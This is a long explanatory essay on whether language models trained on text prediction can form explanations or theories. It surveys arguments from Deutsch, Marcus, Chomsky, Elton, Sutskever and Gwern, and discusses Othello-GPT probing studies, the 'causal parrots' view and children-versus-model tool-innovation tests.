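Slanting light spreads over more ground, so the heat on each square metre is proportional to the sine of the Sun's height. Leaving aside the effect of the atmosphere, London therefore gets about 0.88 ÷ 0.26, or 3.4 times, as much heat at a midsummer noon as at a midwinter one. A place 51.5 degrees south has the same figures with the months reversed. If someone changed the tilt in the explanation to 10 degrees to make it predict milder winters, the noon heights would become 48.5 and 28.5 degrees, and anyone could show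 that this is wrong by measuring a stick's shadow. No small change to the tilt would give both hemispheres winter at once, so if travellers had found that, defenders of the explanation would have had to give it up.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objected that nobody is born knowing about dates, and that learning about them from parents and teachers is also past experience. Deutsch could accept this and reply that the parents passed on a theory of how people number years, which is more than a long run of years beginning with 19.

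What the first step proves depends on how broadly we define "theory". Deutsch would say that even applying the aspirin rule to tomorrow's headache takes a theory, namely that tomorrow's headache is the same kind of thing as yesterday's. In this broad sense the first step is true, but a model that gets ordinary new cases right must then have theories of this modest kind, so the third step is false. The argument needs the narrower sense, in which a theory lets you work out what happens when conditions change in a way that matters.

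### What a model fits when it learns from text

The second step is a fair description of a base model's training, which only improves its predictions of the next token. But the model learns patterns in what people wrote, and people write down explanations as well as events. Calendars from the 1900s show only years beginning with 19, while a library from the 1990s contains many remarks about the coming year 2000, often with explanations of how the numbering works.

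Deutsch answers this too, in a 2025 podcast, Sana's *David Deutsch*. He says that nobody can transfer knowledge directly to another person. The listener has to guess what the speaker means, using the speaker's words and behaviour as clues, and so forms their own version. If that is right, training a model on a million explanations of the seasons isn't enough to give it the explanation. The model would also have to guess the meaning as a listener does, and the second step doesn't address whether it can.

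In *The Gradient*, Marcus argues that prediction is only one component of comprehension. He was replying to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had told *The New Yorker* that predicting the next word perfectly would amount to understanding. Shakespeare's audience, Marcus argues, understood him when he compared somebody to a summer's day, though they didn't expect the comparison. And a reader can predict that a number will follow "the total number is" without working out how many trophies are on the table.

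The Shakespeare example shows that people can understand a sentence without having predicted it. The argument against language models depends on the opposite claim, that a system could predict well without understanding, and the example is irrelevant to that claim. The trophy example is better evidence, because GPT-2 put a number in the right place but gave the wrong one, five. However, training penalises wrong numbers as well as missing ones, so the error shows that GPT-2 had not learned to keep count. It doesn't show that such training could never teach a model to do so.

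Marcus also used GPT-2 in a broader argument about how much of the mind is inborn. John Locke thought that nearly everything comes from experience, while Kant and Chomsky argued for built-in frameworks, and Marcus sides with them. GPT-2 started with no built-in grammar or idea of objects, space, time or cause, and it learned from 40 gigabytes of web text. Marcus calls it an experiment on Locke's hypothesis, and says the experiment has "so far" failed. That was a reasonable reading in January 2020, though a single model can show only how much a network of that size learned from that much text.

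In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argue that machine learning describes and predicts but does not explain, because it proposes no causal mechanisms or physical laws. Their example is a person holding an apple and letting go. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, that gravity is the cause, and that the apple would not have fallen without it.

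In Pearl's terms, their "prediction" answers a question about an intervention, since opening one's hand is a deliberate change. The claim about the apple without gravity is a counterfactual. Chomsky and his co-authors therefore credit machine learning with more than Pearl would grant a system that has only records of which things occur together. Their examples are also a poor test for telling the two kinds of system apart by their answers, because ChatGPT's training text contains "it fell because of gravity" in thousands of forms, so it can write all three statements about the apple. Chomsky would say that it is only repeating them, and a tester would need a case that nobody has written about to find out whether he is right.

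### Whether fitting can lead to a theory

The argument depends mostly on its third step, and Elton gives the fullest defence of it. In statistics, a model generalises if it does well on new examples from the same source as its training data. Elton uses "extrapolation" for doing well on data from a different source without first using any of that data, and argues that scientific theories can do this but fitted models can't. Google's system for detecting eye disease matched human experts in the laboratory but did badly in clinics in Thailand, where the lighting was poor and the images were less sharp. A DeepMind program that played the video game Breakout better than people failed when researchers moved the paddle 3% higher. One of Elton's own models, trained on explosives and propellants, predicted that a sugar molecule would have a high explosive energy.

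According to Elton, these failures happen because such models mostly fill in the gaps between nearby training examples. But none of Elton's examples is a language model, and each system was trained on a narrow set of data. Sugar is unlike anything in the training data of a model that has seen only explosives, while a model trained on a large part of the web has seen a lot of text about sugar.

Elton then tries to make "hard to vary" measurable by distinguishing internal from external variability. Internal variability is how much the inside of a model can change without changing its predictions. Neural networks have a lot of it, since networks that start from different random numbers often end up equally accurate while working differently. Statisticians call the collection of equally good models the Rashomon set. External variability is how much a model must change to fit new data. Elton suggests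 measuring this by the length of the shortest program that turns the old model into one that fits the new data. No general method can calculate that length, so researchers would have to approximate it.

Deutsch's calendar shows how the two measures work. Consider two rules for what a calendar displays:

- Rule A: show 19.
- Rule B: add one to the year every January, and show its first two digits.

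Both rules are right for every year from 1900 to 1999, so both belong to the same Rashomon set. Rule A has to be amended in 2000, while rule B still works. Rule A is shorter, so anyone who chose the simplest rule that fitted the data would have chosen badly. Elton cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who also worries that the simplest model to fit its training data may do poorly in new situations.

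One extra sentence makes the Demeter myth fit the Australian seasons, so its external variability is low, which Elton counts as good. Deutsch counts the ease of that repair against the myth. Their judgments would be closer if one added up the repairs over many discoveries, because the myth would need a new sentence for each, while the explanation based on the Earth's tilt would need none.

The calendar also shows why the third step is not true by definition. Elton treats both scientific theories and predictive models as functions that take in observations and give out predictions. But if a theory is one of the functions a network could represent, training may arrive at it. Whether it does depends on the data and on which of the equally accurate functions training favours. Adding calendars from the 1890s rules out "show 19" but not "show 18 before 1900 and 19 after", so more data does not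 settle the matter by itself. With each further century, however, the patched rule gets longer while the counting rule stays the same, so a preference for short rules eventually favours counting.

Christopher Olah, then at OpenAI, had speculated that larger networks would begin to form "crisp abstractions". Elton found this questionable because the features that networks had learned so far were brittle. That was a fair criticism of the networks of 2020, but it is a much weaker claim than Elton's statement that deep learning will never be capable of certain forms of extrapolation.

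Chomsky and his co-authors defend the third step differently. They quote Popper's remark that scientists seek "powerful and highly improbable theories", and contrast Aristotle's explanation that apples fall because the earth is their natural place with Einstein's that mass bends space-time. A language model favours probable continuations, so it seems unsuited to finding such theories. But this argument uses "improbable" in two senses. Popper meant that a theory which makes more claims has more ways of being wrong, just as "it will rain tomorrow at noon" is less likely to be true than "it will rain tomorrow". A language model's probabilities are about which words come next. In a modern physics textbook, "mass bends space-time" is a very likely continuation of a passage on why apples fall. The objection has more force for a theory that nobody has written down yet, since a base model trained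 on the text available in 1914 would have assigned Einstein's answer almost no probability.

### Guessing and checking in writing

Elton believes that the brain uses two processes. One fits an enormous number of adjustable connections to sensory data, much as deep learning does, and probably accounts for perception and movement, and possibly for much of language. The other makes conjectures, tests them, and discards them entirely when they fail. Elton links the two to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast, automatic System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2.

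Elton also says that conjecture and criticism map onto evolutionary algorithms, which are computer programs that produce variants and keep the ones that pass a test. So by Elton's description, a machine can carry out conjecture and criticism. Deutsch goes further in the Sana podcast and says that brains, chess engines and language models are all equivalent as hardware. He thinks they differ in their programs, and that nobody yet understands the program that makes people creative.

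GPT-2 and the GPT-3 of 2020 usually went straight to an answer, without a step for discarding bad guesses. A reasoning model can write down a guess, check it against the question, and try another. Given the program from Vashishtha and colleagues with the hidden number, it can try each value until the output matches. This is conjecture and refutation on a small scale. It is easy because the problem lists the seven possible values, whereas scientists have no list of possible theories.

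Published text may also be a poor place to learn how to search for an explanation. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* describes the mathematician Timothy Gowers's experience with GPT-5.6 Pro. Gowers points out that mathematicians publish tidy proofs and leave out their dead ends. The model often gave him promising approaches that failed under scrutiny. Its answers also repeatedly described a reduction of the problem to a narrower one, and he lost enthusiasm for these after several repetitions. Reinforcement learning partly makes up for the missing dead ends, because the model produces its own during training and the training weakens whatever led to them.

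This kind of training works best when a program can check the result, and Deutsch thinks this matters a great deal. He calls adding 357 to 753 in one's head mindless, because the aim is fixed in advance. A gardener, by contrast, works out what the garden should be while working on it. By this standard, even settling a stated mathematical question that had been open since 1939, as an AI model did in July 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*), might not count as creating an explanation. But a mathematician who solves a famous problem also has a fixed aim, and few people would call that mindless. Deutsch's distinction does identify questions like the one about trade with France, where criticism has to come from the model's own working or from people.

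### What the critics expected to stay out of reach

Some of the predictions are much easier to check than others, and they don't all cover the same systems.

| Who | What they expected | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2020 | GPT-2 and similar systems cannot follow who did what, where, when and why | A model trained in the same way keeps track reliably in new stories |
| Elton, 2020 | Deep learning will never match the extrapolation that scientific theories achieve | A deep-learning system correctly predicts a kind of phenomenon absent from its data |
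| Chomsky and colleagues, 2023 | Systems like ChatGPT cannot tell the possible from the impossible or explain why | A model gives correct causes and correct what-if answers in cases nobody has described |
| Deutsch, 2025 | Existing language models are not the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general abilities of a human mind | A model solves a deep problem in physics and explains why it chose it |

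Marcus was right about GPT-2. He did not say that every later model would fail his prompts, though he took the failures as a reason to invest in other approaches. GPT-4 later succeeded on his prompts, but that doesn't settle what a model can learn from prediction alone, because GPT-4 was also trained on human ratings and its training data may have included the prompts.

Elton's prediction is the hardest to test, because it depends on what counts as a new kind of phenomenon. Elton also allowed that deep learning could go a long way as data and computing power grew, and that superintelligent machines might work quite differently from people, as aeroplanes fly differently from birds.

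Chomsky and colleagues wrote that a program like ChatGPT "may well" take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to people, when it means that there is no point in talking to him. They reasoned that the program might follow the pattern of "John ate", which means that John ate something or other. This prediction is easy to check, but although they print a long exchange with ChatGPT about whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable, they print no answer from it about John. A correct answer now would prove little, because linguists have discussed the sentence since the 1980s and the training data may include those discussions. A better test would use new sentences of the same form, such as "Maria is too proud to argue with".

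The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted with delight in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that many people who doubted language models declined to defend the essay. He also quoted Christopher Manning, a professor of linguistics, who found it sad that Chomsky, a great innovator, was now trying to block new approaches. Manning was criticizing Chomsky's attitude, so the argument about explanation has to be judged separately.

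Deutsch kept to his view through 2025. In the Sana podcast he said that language models help him write perhaps twice as fast and are going in a great direction, but that it is "almost the opposite" of the direction towards AGI. In *David Deutsch*, a December interview for *The Spectator* (Colwell, 2025), he said that AGI was nowhere near and that existing language models were not the way to achieve it. When the podcast's hosts asked what would be a sign of progress, he said it would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, rather than anything in the machine. People could then write a program to match the theory.

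Deutsch has also accepted a test that a machine could pass without any such theory. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a public conversation on 24 September 2025 between Deutsch and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman asked him to imagine that a future GPT-8 had worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile quantum physics with Einstein's account of gravity, and could say why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He reasoned that people show general intelligence by choosing what to work on, guessing at explanations and criticising them. A language model that passed the test would have started from text prediction, so by accepting it Deutsch allowed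 that evidence could overturn his view of where such models lead.

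## The view that good enough prediction requires explanations

Ilya Sutskever rejects the third step of the critics' argument. He told *The New Yorker* that predicting the next word perfectly would amount to understanding, and he thinks a model can fit the patterns in text only up to a point unless it grasps what produced them. He gave an example to Greenberg (2022) in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast. A model has read a detective novel up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the culprit, and must predict the name. With eight suspects, a model that knows only the cast can do no better than give each a one-in-eight chance, while a model that has followed the clues might narrow the choice to two.

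Sutskever added that "understanding" is a nebulous idea, whereas anyone can measure how well a network predicts text and try to improve it. In 2023 he put the claim more strongly, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that to predict the next token well, a model has to understand the reality that led somebody to write it, including people's thoughts, feelings and habits.

### Why a good predictor might need the rule

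Sutskever has also defended the idea by way of compression. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* summarises his argument, from a talk in Berkeley, that good compressors can become good predictors. If two people have identical copies of a language model, one can send the other a text by transmitting only the information the model fails to predict. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, a token at 1/8 takes three bits, and a token at probability p takes log2(1/p) bits. This is the same as the training penalty, with logarithms to base 2, so training that lowers the penalty also makes the model a better compressor.

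The model also takes up space. To compress a long text full of worked sums such as 417 + 385 = 802, a compressor could store the answers to all one million sums of two numbers below 1,000. Each answer needs 11 bits because it can be as large as 1,998. Or the compressor could store the method children learn at school, which needs a table for adding two digits with or without a carry (200 entries of 5 bits each) and an instruction to work from right to left, for which I allow 2,000 bits.

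Table of sums: 1,000,000 × 11 = 11,000,000 bits

Rule: 200 × 5 + 2,000 = 3,000 bits

For numbers of up to ten digits, the table would need 10^20 entries, while the rule would stay the same length. But if the text contains only a hundred sums, neither is worth storing. Guessing evenly among the possible answers takes 11 bits per sum, or 1,100 bits in all, and storing the rule saves bits only after about 270 sums.

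The writer Gwern Branwen makes the same comparison for neural networks in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He guesses that a general method of addition would take up as much space in a network as tens of thousands of memorised sums. A network trained on few sums should therefore memorise them, while one trained on enough sums should switch to the general method, perhaps suddenly.

Training penalises bad predictions but not the amount of information stored, so it is not exactly like compression. However, a network has a fixed number of parameters for everything it learns. GPT-3 was also trained on only about half of its text collection, so most passages appeared at most once. Memorising a passage does not lower the penalty if the passage never appears again.

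A model can also predict the last line of a physics solution better if it can do the physics. Suppose a textbook solution ends with the number of seconds a dropped stone takes to fall from a 20-metre tower, ignoring air resistance. A model that has learned only what such solutions look like might spread its probability evenly over the hundred values from 0.1 to 10.0, for a loss of 6.6 bits. A model that can calculate √(2 × 20 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 2.0 can put 99% on the right value, for a loss of about 0.015 bits. Memorised answers don't help for long, because the next book has a 23-metre tower or sets the problem on Mars.

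### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple networks and simple learning methods, applied to varied data at a large enough scale. Gwern's argument for it starts from the fact that people's writing relies on logic, causality and the permanence of objects, mostly without mentioning them. A model learns the easy regularities first. Guessing at random takes 8 bits per character. Knowing how common each letter is reduces this to about 5, and knowing which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4, while people reach about 0.7.

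The prediction errors that remain late in training are hard to eliminate and barely affect the average loss. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random incurs one extra bit of loss, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Mistakes about whether a character in a story is alive add far less to the average because they are so rare. Gwern concludes that the last bits of improvement require the deepest understanding, and that a model would have to reason about causes to close the remaining gap to human prediction.

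Gwern read the change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as evidence for this. GPT-3 was far larger but had much the same design, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which GPT-2 mostly could not. He wrote that the loss (the average penalty per token) had halved, from about 3.3 to about 1.73. But his GPT-2 figure is in bits, and the GPT-3 figure comes from an OpenAI formula that uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by only a quarter. This slightly strengthens his broader point, because a modest fall in loss came with a large change in what the model could do. It also shows that average loss is a poor guide to which abilities will appear.

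Gwern called the argument "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him, because other methods that would solve AI in theory need computers bigger than the universe. He thought the subtle cases might need more text than exists, or that a model might go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that the approach worked in practice.

### How far near-perfect prediction falls short

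Sutskever's claim is strongest for a perfect predictor, but no model predicts perfectly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of the claim for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, such as board games. If a model allows exactly the legal next moves in every position, it has recovered the rules of the game. But a model can come very close to this standard without containing any information about the board.

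Their example is a form of Connect 4 in which players go on dropping discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. Suppose that each column holds 1,000 discs. A model that always picks a column at random can go wrong only when some column is full. Each column can have any height from 0 to 1,000, so the share of positions with no full column is

(1000 ÷ 1001)^7 ≈ 0.993

In more than 99% of positions, then, the random model cannot make an illegal move.

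Mechanisms may matter just as rarely in ordinary text. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a calculation like the one about the stone, and that doing the calculation saves 6.6 bits. The average saving is 0.00066 bits per token, compared with GPT-3's loss of about 2.5 bits per token. A model could reduce its loss as much by getting slightly better at predicting surnames. Defenders of the view can reply that training corrects the physics error each time it occurs, however rare it is, so enough text will remove it. That may be true, but we can't tell from the loss how much text is enough.

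A shortcut can also give the right answer. Someone who has read a hundred detective novels may guess, without following the clues, that the least suspicious guest is the culprit, and be right often enough to score well.

A lot of text is also false. A good predictor must expect the word "flat" when a flat-earther is about to state the shape of the Earth, and a wrong total in a weak pupil's homework. Gwern's answer is that there are many ways to be wrong but only one truth, so the truth is what keeps predicting well. Knowing the right total does help to predict the pupil's answer, which is probably close. But a model that knows the right total may still write a wrong one if the prompt looks like that pupil's work.

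Patel raised the related problem that a model that learns to predict people may never surpass them. Sutskever suggested asking the model what a person of great insight would do, even if no such person exists. Patel asked where the model would get that insight, and Sutskever said it would come from data about ordinary people. This is extrapolation, which Elton doubted fitted models could do.

### Do the failures go away or only move?

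Scott Alexander reran Marcus's prompts to support a general argument he made in Astral Codex Ten. He described a pattern in which somebody releases an impressive model, and a critic, usually Marcus, finds simple tasks it fails and concludes that they require true intelligence. A larger model of the same kind then does those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Alexander argued that if the failures had shown that a faculty was missing, making the model larger should not have fixed them. He accepted that this doesn't prove Marcus wrong, since fixing one silly habit of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, would not give it anything like human intelligence.

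In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right, but he saw "zero qualitative change". He thought the larger models had more data about how people string words together but still no model of the world. He offered a bet that he and Davis, given free access to GPT-4, would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, though they might need three paragraphs to trip it up instead of one. Davis had just asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, adding "Let's think step by step", a phrase that had raised scores on some tests. GPT-3 answered nine months, after listing a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow.

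Alexander replied in a second post on Astral Codex Ten and turned the bet down because he also expected failures. Both men predicted that GPT-4 would be better than GPT-3 and still make mistakes, so the bet could not have settled their disagreement, which was about whether the improvement would stop short of human ability. Alexander estimated that the brain has a hundred trillion parameters, a figure he called "irresponsible". By his rounding, that is a thousand times as many as GPT-3 had. He saw no reason to conclude from two small models, the larger of them clearly better, that one the size of a brain would fail.

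Alexander also doubted that people have a separate faculty for modelling the world. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. The ten-point gap means little with only one child tested, but a five-year-old isn't missing a part of the brain that adults have. Alexander thinks that people build logical reasoning out of pattern-matching, with practice and schooling. As evidence he cites the Soviet psychologist Luria, who told a peasant in Uzbekistan that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow. Asked what colour the bears there are, the peasant replied, "I do not talk of what I have not seen." This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the peasant went on to say that an old man who had seen a white bear there could be believed. The peasant may have been objecting to vouching for a stranger's claim.

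Alexander was close to 50–50 on whether this account of reasoning was true. He claimed only that Marcus had not ruled it out, and he was right. But better scores don't establish the account either, since a model that had simply memorised more text would also improve. Telling the two apart requires looking inside the model.

### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Anyone given only a list of moves therefore has to work out who holds each square.

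Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, not the rules or any mention of a board. On new games its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test for memorisation, they retrained it without the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, a quarter of all possible games. Its first choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

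They then trained probes, small programs that predict the state of each square from the numbers inside the network. The best probe got about 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal numbers until the probe's output for one square switched to a different colour. They then compared the network's moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is the study's best evidence against the critics' third step, because the network applied the rules to boards that could not have come from its training games.

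Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the network's internal numbers, did badly in that study. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network records squares as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Linear probes that used this coding were right about up to 99.6% of squares, against 75% for black and white. They also found that late in the game the network often computed the legal moves before it had finished working out the board. They suspect it uses a shortcut, since most of the empty squares are likely to be legal by then.

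Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on one network.

The network's way of updating its board is less tidy. Researchers had found a neuron that responds when a player has just played A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is often right but sometimes wrong, so other neurons must correct it. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. In one layer, short rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well, but not the rest. Othello-GPT seems to maintain an accurate board using many rules of thumb, each for particular squares. One would expect a shorter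 method from the compression argument, but a network with 25 million parameters and only one board game to learn is under little pressure to find one.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained single networks on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a version in which only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. The same moves can lead to different boards in the two games. The networks represented both games in largely the same way, and a probe trained on one game could edit the other's board almost as well as its own probe could. Where the rules conflicted, a mechanism in the middle layers determined which set the network applied, and the researchers could switch it. This is closer to what a what-if question requires, though the network had already trained on 20 million games under each set of rules.

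Chawla and colleagues call an internal representation a world model if one can reconstruct from it the hidden state of whatever produced the data. Othello-GPT's board qualifies, but this is a much lower standard than Deutsch's for an explanation. A network can also meet it and still contain serious errors. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the networks' turns were legal, they usually found the shortest route, and probes seemed to find the taxi's current location inside them. But the street map reconstructed from their predictions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist, and their route-finding broke down when the researchers introduced detours. The researchers also found that networks could play legal moves in Othello without keeping a coherent board.

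The choice of training data may explain part of the difference. Expert players avoid most legal moves, much as writers leave out most of what could happen. When Li and colleagues trained a network on championship games, 5.17% of its first choices were illegal. But it also had only about 112,000 games to learn from, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the players' strategy and how much from having less data.

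### What the view predicted for later models

In his version of this view, Gwern made precise forecasts of the loss but almost none of abilities. He projected that a GPT-4 trained with a thousand times as much compute as GPT-3 would reach a loss of about 1.24, but he answered "I don't know" to his own question about what such a model could do.

Alexander was more specific. In 2022 he gave these probabilities:

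- 97% that by 2030 there would be a language model which Marcus himself would call significantly better than those of 2022.
- 66% that by 2030 one would make few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old.
- 90% that the first widely accepted AGI would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3.
- 66% that it would also do without the hand-built symbolic systems that Marcus recommends.
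- 40% that it would need no further change of paradigm at all, beyond things like sensors and longer inputs.

The last figure is the one that tests the scaling hypothesis in its strong form, and Alexander gave it less than even odds.

Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that models were bad at reasoning in several steps mainly when they could not "think out loud", and that better base models and special training would both help. Reasoning models support this, but because they are trained on checked answers, they are poor evidence that good enough prediction requires explanations.

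By November 2025 Sutskever had become more doubtful about scale. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, another interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but not transform everything. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows far less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models still make. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100. Eight months later an AI model settled the mathematical question that had been open since 1939, so weak generalisation did not rule out hard new results in a field where programs can check the work. Sutskever's view of the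 difficulty was now roughly the same as Elton's, that it lay in how models deal with cases unlike their training, though he thought, as Elton did not, that deep learning could do anything.

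## The view that models pass on explanations people have written

One view falls between those of the critics, who think that text prediction cannot produce explanations, and Sutskever, who thinks that good enough prediction requires them. It holds that models pass on explanations people have written, much as a library does. People write down causes as well as events, so a model that has learned what they say about causes can answer many what-if questions correctly, even if it has never worked out from evidence how any cause operates.

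If models pass on explanations people have written, they should do well on counterfactual questions that people have discussed and badly on questions that need the same sort of reasoning but that nobody has discussed. For example, a model should be able to say what would happen to the tides if the Moon vanished, because popular science writers have often described this, though nobody has seen it happen. Critics like Elton, by contrast, expect a model to fail on events unlike any on record. Sutskever would expect a good enough model to answer both kinds of question.

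### A causal fact as one more correlation

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) state this position most precisely, in *Causal Parrots*. They ask why language models often answer intervention questions correctly, even though the models learn only which words go with which and Pearl's ranking implies that this should not be enough. They suggest that the models can do so because their training text states what causes what.

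Their example is altitude and temperature. Suppose somebody measures the temperature in many towns and finds that it is 15 degrees at sea level and falls by 6.5 degrees with each kilometre of height. Two equations fit these readings equally well:

temperature = 15 − 6.5 × altitude

altitude = (15 − temperature) ÷ 6.5

The two equations conflict if they are read as causal claims. If altitude determines temperature, a thermometer carried up two kilometres will read 2 degrees. If the causation runs the other way, cooling a seaside town to 2 degrees will raise it two kilometres. Some statistical methods can choose between the equations from the scatter in real readings, given assumptions about what causes the scatter. But anyone with an encyclopedia can read that air gets colder with height.

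Zečević and colleagues describe this shortcut with two structural causal models. One represents the weather, with altitude and temperature as its variables. The other represents statements and here needs only one variable, whose value might be "altitude affects temperature", "temperature affects altitude" or "neither affects the other". They call the model of statements "meta" if someone can answer intervention questions about the weather just by observing its variables. Someone who observes the value "altitude affects temperature" knows that moving a thermometer to a higher altitude changes its reading, and that cooling a town does not change the town's altitude.

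A language model treats that value like any other string of words. Suppose that 95 of every 100 passages that raise the question go on to say that altitude affects temperature. A well-trained model will then give that answer a probability of about 95%, though it has never measured temperature at different altitudes. It would give the same probability to a false claim that writers had repeated as often. This is why Zečević and colleagues call such models causal parrots. They regard learning from measurements as closer to understanding.

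Their own calculation, however, requires more than reciting what people have written. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, presumably because wealth produces both. In their simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A rich country has an even chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, separately, an even chance of winning many prizes, while a poor country does neither. So half of the big chocolate eaters win many prizes, but only a quarter of all countries do. If a world government made every country eat a lot of chocolate, the share winning many prizes would still be a quarter. To get that answer, one has to combine the statement that chocolate does not affect prizes with the fact that a quarter of countries ordinarily win many.

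Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the right answer appeared in its training text and fits that text best. To prove this, they would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the text, show that reciting those facts minimizes the training loss, and show that models do recite them. They judged the first two steps infeasible or extremely difficult and tested only whether models give the facts.

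### How well the parrots recite

They tested GPT-3, Luminous (from the German company Aleph Alpha) and Meta's OPT, and later GPT-4. For six small causal systems, they asked about every pair of variables in both directions and in five wordings. One system consisted of altitude and temperature, which gave ten questions. Judging by its scores, GPT-3 appears to have affirmed a link once, in the right direction, and denied it the other nine times. GPT-4 got the direction right with one wording, affirmed the link both ways with three, and denied it with one. The scoring counts yes in both directions as an error. This is harsh because three of the wordings, such as "Are X and Y causally related?", are only about whether a link exists.

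GPT-3 therefore usually failed to recite a fact that Zečević and colleagues had chosen because it was easy to find in print. They concluded that the models were weak parrots. But poor recitation does little to support their conjecture, since critics of every kind expected GPT-3 to make mistakes.

Another of their examples fits the conjecture much better. Asked whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, GPT-3 chose the metal. The researchers then had it continue a sentence that gave this as most people's answer, followed by "but in reality", and GPT-3 wrote that the two weigh the same. The new wording only made the text look like one in which a writer corrects a common mistake, without adding any information about metal or feathers.

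The results on questions about chains of causes are harder to explain as repetition of what people have written. One such question is "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", and the chains have up to ten letters. GPT-3 got 45% of the twenty questions right, while answering yes every time would have scored 75%. It got all twenty right after it was given a few worked examples. GPT-4 needed no examples, but an early version of the paper was already online when OpenAI trained it, so its training data may have included the questions.

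Another set of six questions used invented words, such as "quab" and "blaong". GPT-3 got none of them right and GPT-4 got all six right. Encyclopedias don't cover invented words, so if GPT-4 repeated anything it had read, it was the general rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Applying a general rule to new terms is part of what the critics said models could not do.

The idea spread in a stronger form than its evidence supported. *Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) cites *Causal Parrots* as having pointed out that models recite causal knowledge without understanding it, and adds that models may be good explainers of known causes "but not good causal reasoners". Zečević and colleagues, who wrote *Causal Parrots*, had said they could give no definitive answer.

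### Imitation and innovation

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, the psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) reached a similar view from studying children. They think it is a mistake to ask how intelligent a language model is, because they see it as a cultural technology, like writing, print or the library. Such technologies let people use what others have found out.

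Yiu and her co-authors distinguish two ways of acquiring knowledge. Imitation copies what others already know or do, while innovation produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world, and its results can turn out to be wrong. Children experiment, but they also imitate, sometimes copying every step of an action they have watched, including steps that contribute nothing to the result. Psychologists call this overimitation. Yiu and her co-authors argue that nothing in a language model's training is designed to seek the truth, so they expect it to imitate well and innovate poorly.

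They tested this with everyday objects. In one problem, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a teapot, whose round base could be traced; or a stove, which is no help. For comparison, they also asked which object goes best with a compass, where the expected answer is the ruler. They put both kinds of question to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five models. The models got every question six times, once for each order of the three options.

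| Who answered | Which object goes with the usual tool? | Which object would do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023) | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5, from Google | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3 | 60% | 9% |

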